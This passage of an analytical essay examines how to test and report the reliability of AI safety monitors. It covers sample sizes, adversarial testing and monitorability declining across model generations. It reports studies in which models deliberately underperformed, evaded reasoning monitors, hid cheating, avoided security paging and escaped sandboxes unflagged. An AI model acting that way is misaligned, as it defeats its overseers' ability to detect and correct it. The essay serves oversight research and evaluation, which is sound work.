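These limits assume that the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the monitor will check later. If the developer made her 300 cases by paraphrasing 30 originals, she may have little more evidence than 30 cases would give, and the limit could be nearly 10%. Real cases of an AI system misbehaving may be scarcer still. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) considers a developer who has verified only one to three of them. A monitor that caught all three could still miss 63% of such cases.

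She could ask a language model to write more cases. When Tyagi and Heimersheim did this to train probes to detect spam, doubling the spam examples with generated ones helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Performance dropped when they multiplied the examples by 10 or 20, which suggests that the probes had begun to learn the generated style. Synthetic test cases could mislead similarly, because a monitor might catch all 300 by recognising the language model's style.

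An adversary's cases do not come from the same source as the test cases. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without a miss, and an adversary who discovers which cases it misses can submit only those. Passing 3,000 cases without a miss would lower the 95% upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, but would reveal little about how hard the remaining misses are to find.

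### Claims that need an adversary

Testing a monitor on new data is enough to support claims about how well it works on people and systems with no reason to evade it. Claims about those that do have a reason require testing against an adversary with roughly the same capabilities as the real one.

| Claim about the monitor | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| It catches ordinary users' harmful requests on new topics | A transfer test on labelled requests about those topics |
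| It catches accidental misbehaviour in longer tasks | A transfer test on long tasks, with the threshold fixed beforehand |
| It catches users who keep trying after a refusal | Attackers who see only what users see and get a realistic number of attempts |
| It catches an agent that wants to avoid detection | A model with instructions to evade the monitor and whatever a deployed agent might know about it |
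| It still works after training against its score | A training run against the monitor, with a separate measure of misbehaviour |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, shows that how well a monitor works can depend heavily on the adversary. OpenAI instructed Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and had a monitor look for signs of this in their written reasoning. Telling Astra about the monitor made little difference to how often it was caught. But when OpenAI told the models to evade the monitor, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes and less than 11% of Astra's. On a programming benchmark, the monitor caught none of Astra's.

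Accidental misbehaviour and evasion are also harder to separate than the table implies. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when the prompt mentioned the monitor, even without asking Astra to evade it. A monitor that also read the model's actions still caught every attack. A deployed model may well have information about its monitor, so even a test of accidental misbehaviour should include runs in which the model has been told it is monitored.

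### Weak attacks and artificial attacks

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how the AI Security Institute's researchers produced the test attacks. A developer who tested only with weak attacks could therefore conclude that a mediocre monitor was nearly perfect.

Testers can use the strongest attacks available, but these may not resemble what a real system would do. Testers usually have to assign the harmful task, then remove their instructions from the transcript before the monitor reads it. The agent's reasoning may still mention a "side task" that is missing from the instructions the monitor sees. Griffin, Makins and colleagues warn in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that such artefacts affect the monitor's judgement. If they make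 the agent look suspicious, the test will overstate the monitor's performance, because an agent pursuing its own goal might leave no such clue. Training an attacker over many attempts could instead make the monitor look worse than it is, because a deployed agent may never get that much practice.

A developer can therefore treat a measured miss rate as an upper limit on the rate in deployment only by explaining why the test attacks are at least as hard to detect as real ones, or as a lower limit only by explaining why they are at least as easy to detect. Griffin and colleagues call such an explanation a legitimacy argument and say that making a convincing one remains an open problem.

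The attacker's skill also affects the score. On one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol because Astra was worse at hiding the same leak. Someone comparing the two scores might have thought Astra was more open about what it was doing.

A model that evades a monitor in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have deliberately underperformed. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* advises against trusting any test of a model's ability to sabotage or underperform unless the testers are confident they are smarter than the model. That advice should apply only when the model fails to evade the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra, when asked, could make its cheating on programming tasks harder to detect, and acknowledges that a misaligned model could use this kind of control to mislead its testers.

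Testing a monitor on real incidents avoids the problem of artificial attacks, but the test includes only misbehaviour that people noticed. AISI checked a monitor for cheating in its evaluations against cases people had found by hand, and treated the monitor's counts as lower limits. This was sensible because the monitor might also be more likely to miss cheating that people had missed. A developer can report results separately for real incidents, moderately strong attacks and the strongest available attacks, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on which test cases are used.

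### What a validation report should contain

A report should give the miss rate at a false-positive rate the developer could tolerate in deployment. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. A monitor that flagged 1% of that many harmless tasks would raise about 540 false alarms. Scores that combine the two error rates can hide how many false alarms a monitor raises. OpenAI summarises many of its results with g-mean², the share of harmful cases caught multiplied by the share of harmless cases passed. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.81, and so does one that catches 82% and flags 1%, although it raises a tenth as many false alarms.

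The report should also say what counts as catching a case. When OpenAI tested sabotage in a copy of its own systems, Astra almost never completed the sabotage unflagged if a specialised monitor could read both its reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's production system assigns each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest one, which Astra had some success at avoiding. A flag that staff read the next day may be soon enough to help improve a future model, but too late to stop an agent that is copying protected files.

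Reports should give the results and number of cases for each shift separately. OpenAI's card breaks its results down by test environment, which changes how we should interpret the average. Astra's reasoning gave a monitor less information than Sol's did, mostly because it was shorter. In three environments, the gap largely closed when both models reasoned at similar length. It persisted in two others, one of which tests for destructive actions. Elsewhere, an apparent advantage for Astra came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed when watching Sol.

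For attacks, the report should show how the miss rate changes with the adversary's effort. OpenAI's card has such a curve for jailbreaks, in which the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n. The same curve would work for a monitor, with effort measured in attempts, computing power or training steps. The length of the watched model's reasoning is a poor measure of effort, because Astra evaded the monitor that read only its reasoning less often at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it had more chances to mention its hidden task.

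Readers also need to know what the adversary knew and could query. OpenAI's internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards. Testers at four outside organisations could see which stages of the safeguards blocked them, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is better evidence than the same result from testers with ordinary accounts.

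A test of a monitor should include some attackers that weren't used to train it. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the prompts, depending on the subject, while Sol refused between 5.8% and 59%. But the attackers had written these prompts to beat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. A held-out attacker also gives weaker evidence if its developer built it much like the attackers used in training.

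A low miss rate means little if the monitor doesn't cover the harmful activity. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of activity and misses 1% of the harmful cases it checks. If harmful cases are spread evenly across all activity, it misses 10.9% of them overall, but an adversary who can choose where to act will use the 10% that isn't covered. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test six claims about the companies' monitors, including that the monitors cover all internal uses of a model, would detect a rogue deployment, and are themselves trustworthy.

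Monitoring in practice can miss some of what an agent does. OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers does not cover one older interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitoring cannot link some requests into a complete record of what the agent did. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra through an interface meant for users, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor tested on complete transcripts might do much worse on incomplete ones.

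### Company policies and official guidance

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards for Astra even while only the company's own staff could use the model. OpenAI's leaders based their decision to release it partly on an internal report about those safeguards. The system card publicly summarises the report but omits details that might help attackers. That risk is a good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, but a developer can publish error rates, attempt counts and the attackers' level of access without explaining how any attack worked.

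The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) describes a 2025 position paper calling for developers to measure and report how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning. Under the EU's code of practice, developers submit such reports to the European AI Office. The reports are most useful if regulators can compare them across companies, which would require companies to count misses at similar false-positive rates and against adversaries of similar strength.

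British guidance is at an earlier stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements, so companies still have a lot of freedom to choose which tests they publish. A company that tests against stronger attackers could look worse than a less careful competitor.

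METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using test results to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an AI agent needs. This seems more useful than setting a single pass mark. A monitor that misses 20% of determined attacks might be good enough for an agent that drafts documents, while an agent with access to a company's model weights would need more monitors, human review or tighter restrictions.

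### How quickly results go out of date

A monitor's test result depends on both the monitor and the model it was tested on. Monitorability is how well monitors can catch misbehaviour by a particular AI system, and if it falls, an unchanged monitor will miss more. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in May 2026 to assess how oversight was likely to erode. By December, the AI Security Institute's tests of new models showed that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, and Taylor and colleagues report that some had weakened faster than expected.

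One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Astra can solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the December report. Another group, using data up to April 2026, had forecast that models would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same group, later estimated that Astra's figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes. A developer who had used the forecast to schedule her monitor's next test would have waited far too long.

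Monitors that read only actions have also done worse in some tests. The AI Security Institute tested models in simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can access. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without the monitor flagging them, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers used a pre-release version of Mythos without its safeguards, and left out the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

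The 45% depends on both how often the model escaped and how often the monitor missed an escape, so it is not a miss rate. If half of a model's attempts succeed and the monitor misses 30% of the escapes, the figure would be 15%. If every attempt succeeds, it would be 30%, although the monitor is no worse. The result shows that the danger from unflagged escapes has grown, but we would need the two rates separately to tell how much of the increase came from evasion. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

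OpenAI's results are more encouraging for monitors that read everything. Astra never escaped a sandbox without such a monitor detecting it, and it could not hide difficult mathematical work from one. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that don't require written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model might need written reasoning to carry out a harmful plan without having to write anything that sounds harmful. The mathematics test doesn't rule this out, because the monitor was looking for mathematics unrelated to the main task, which any written working would reveal.

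OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident in its current monitors. It says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour generalises. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that confidence should already have fallen. The sandbagging results support that view for claims based only on a model's written reasoning.

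Developers should therefore repeat both the transfer and the adversarial tests whenever the monitored model changes. OpenAI already has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model. A prompted monitor runs on a new model's transcripts without adjustment, so developers can more easily forget that its old miss rate may no longer apply.

### A study that would answer the question

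To find out whether monitors that transfer better also resist adversaries better, researchers would need to test many of them in both ways. The number needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

where 1.96 corresponds to significance at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. For r = 0.5, artanh(r) is 0.549 and n is 29. For a correlation of 0.36, the strongest that Taori and colleagues found between image classifiers' resistance to attacks and their robustness to natural shifts, n is about 58.

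The monitors would need to be built independently, with different training data, designs and underlying models, unlike Google's probes, which all read the same layer of one model. Each monitor would also need enough test cases to limit measurement error. If that error reduced a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.4, the study would need 47 monitors.

Researchers would set every monitor to flag the same share of harmless cases, such as 1%, so that a monitor could not look robust by flagging nearly everything. They would measure how many harmful cases each monitor misses under several natural shifts in the data, once with the original threshold and once with a threshold reset to flag the same share of the new harmless cases. The first result is the miss rate a developer would experience, and the second shows how well the monitor separates harmful cases from harmless ones after the shift.

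The adversaries should include one that rewrites each case once without feedback, one that tries repeatedly using the monitor's verdicts, and one trained on the monitor's scores. Each should get the same budget against every monitor, and a separate check should confirm that the altered cases are still harmful. Training the watched model against the monitor should be a separate experiment, because it changes the model as well as the cases.

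The analysis would also have to control for accuracy on ordinary test data. Write T for transfer, R for resistance and A for ordinary accuracy. The partial correlation between T and R is

(r_TR − r_TA · r_RA) / √((1 − r_TA²)(1 − r_RA²)).

If transfer and resistance have a correlation of 0.6, but each has a correlation of 0.7 with ordinary accuracy, their partial correlation controlling for accuracy is only 0.22. Most of the apparent link would then come from some monitors being better overall. Controlling for accuracy raises the number of monitors needed from 29 to 30.

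Each team could test whether improving transfer also improves resistance by building its monitor twice, with and without more varied training data. Comparing each team's two versions would remove most of the effect of differences between teams. If the two versions were about equally resistant, and the correlation between transfer and resistance was also near zero, developers would have good reason to stop treating transfer as a sign of resistance. But with 29 monitors, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.37 to 0.37, which would rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.
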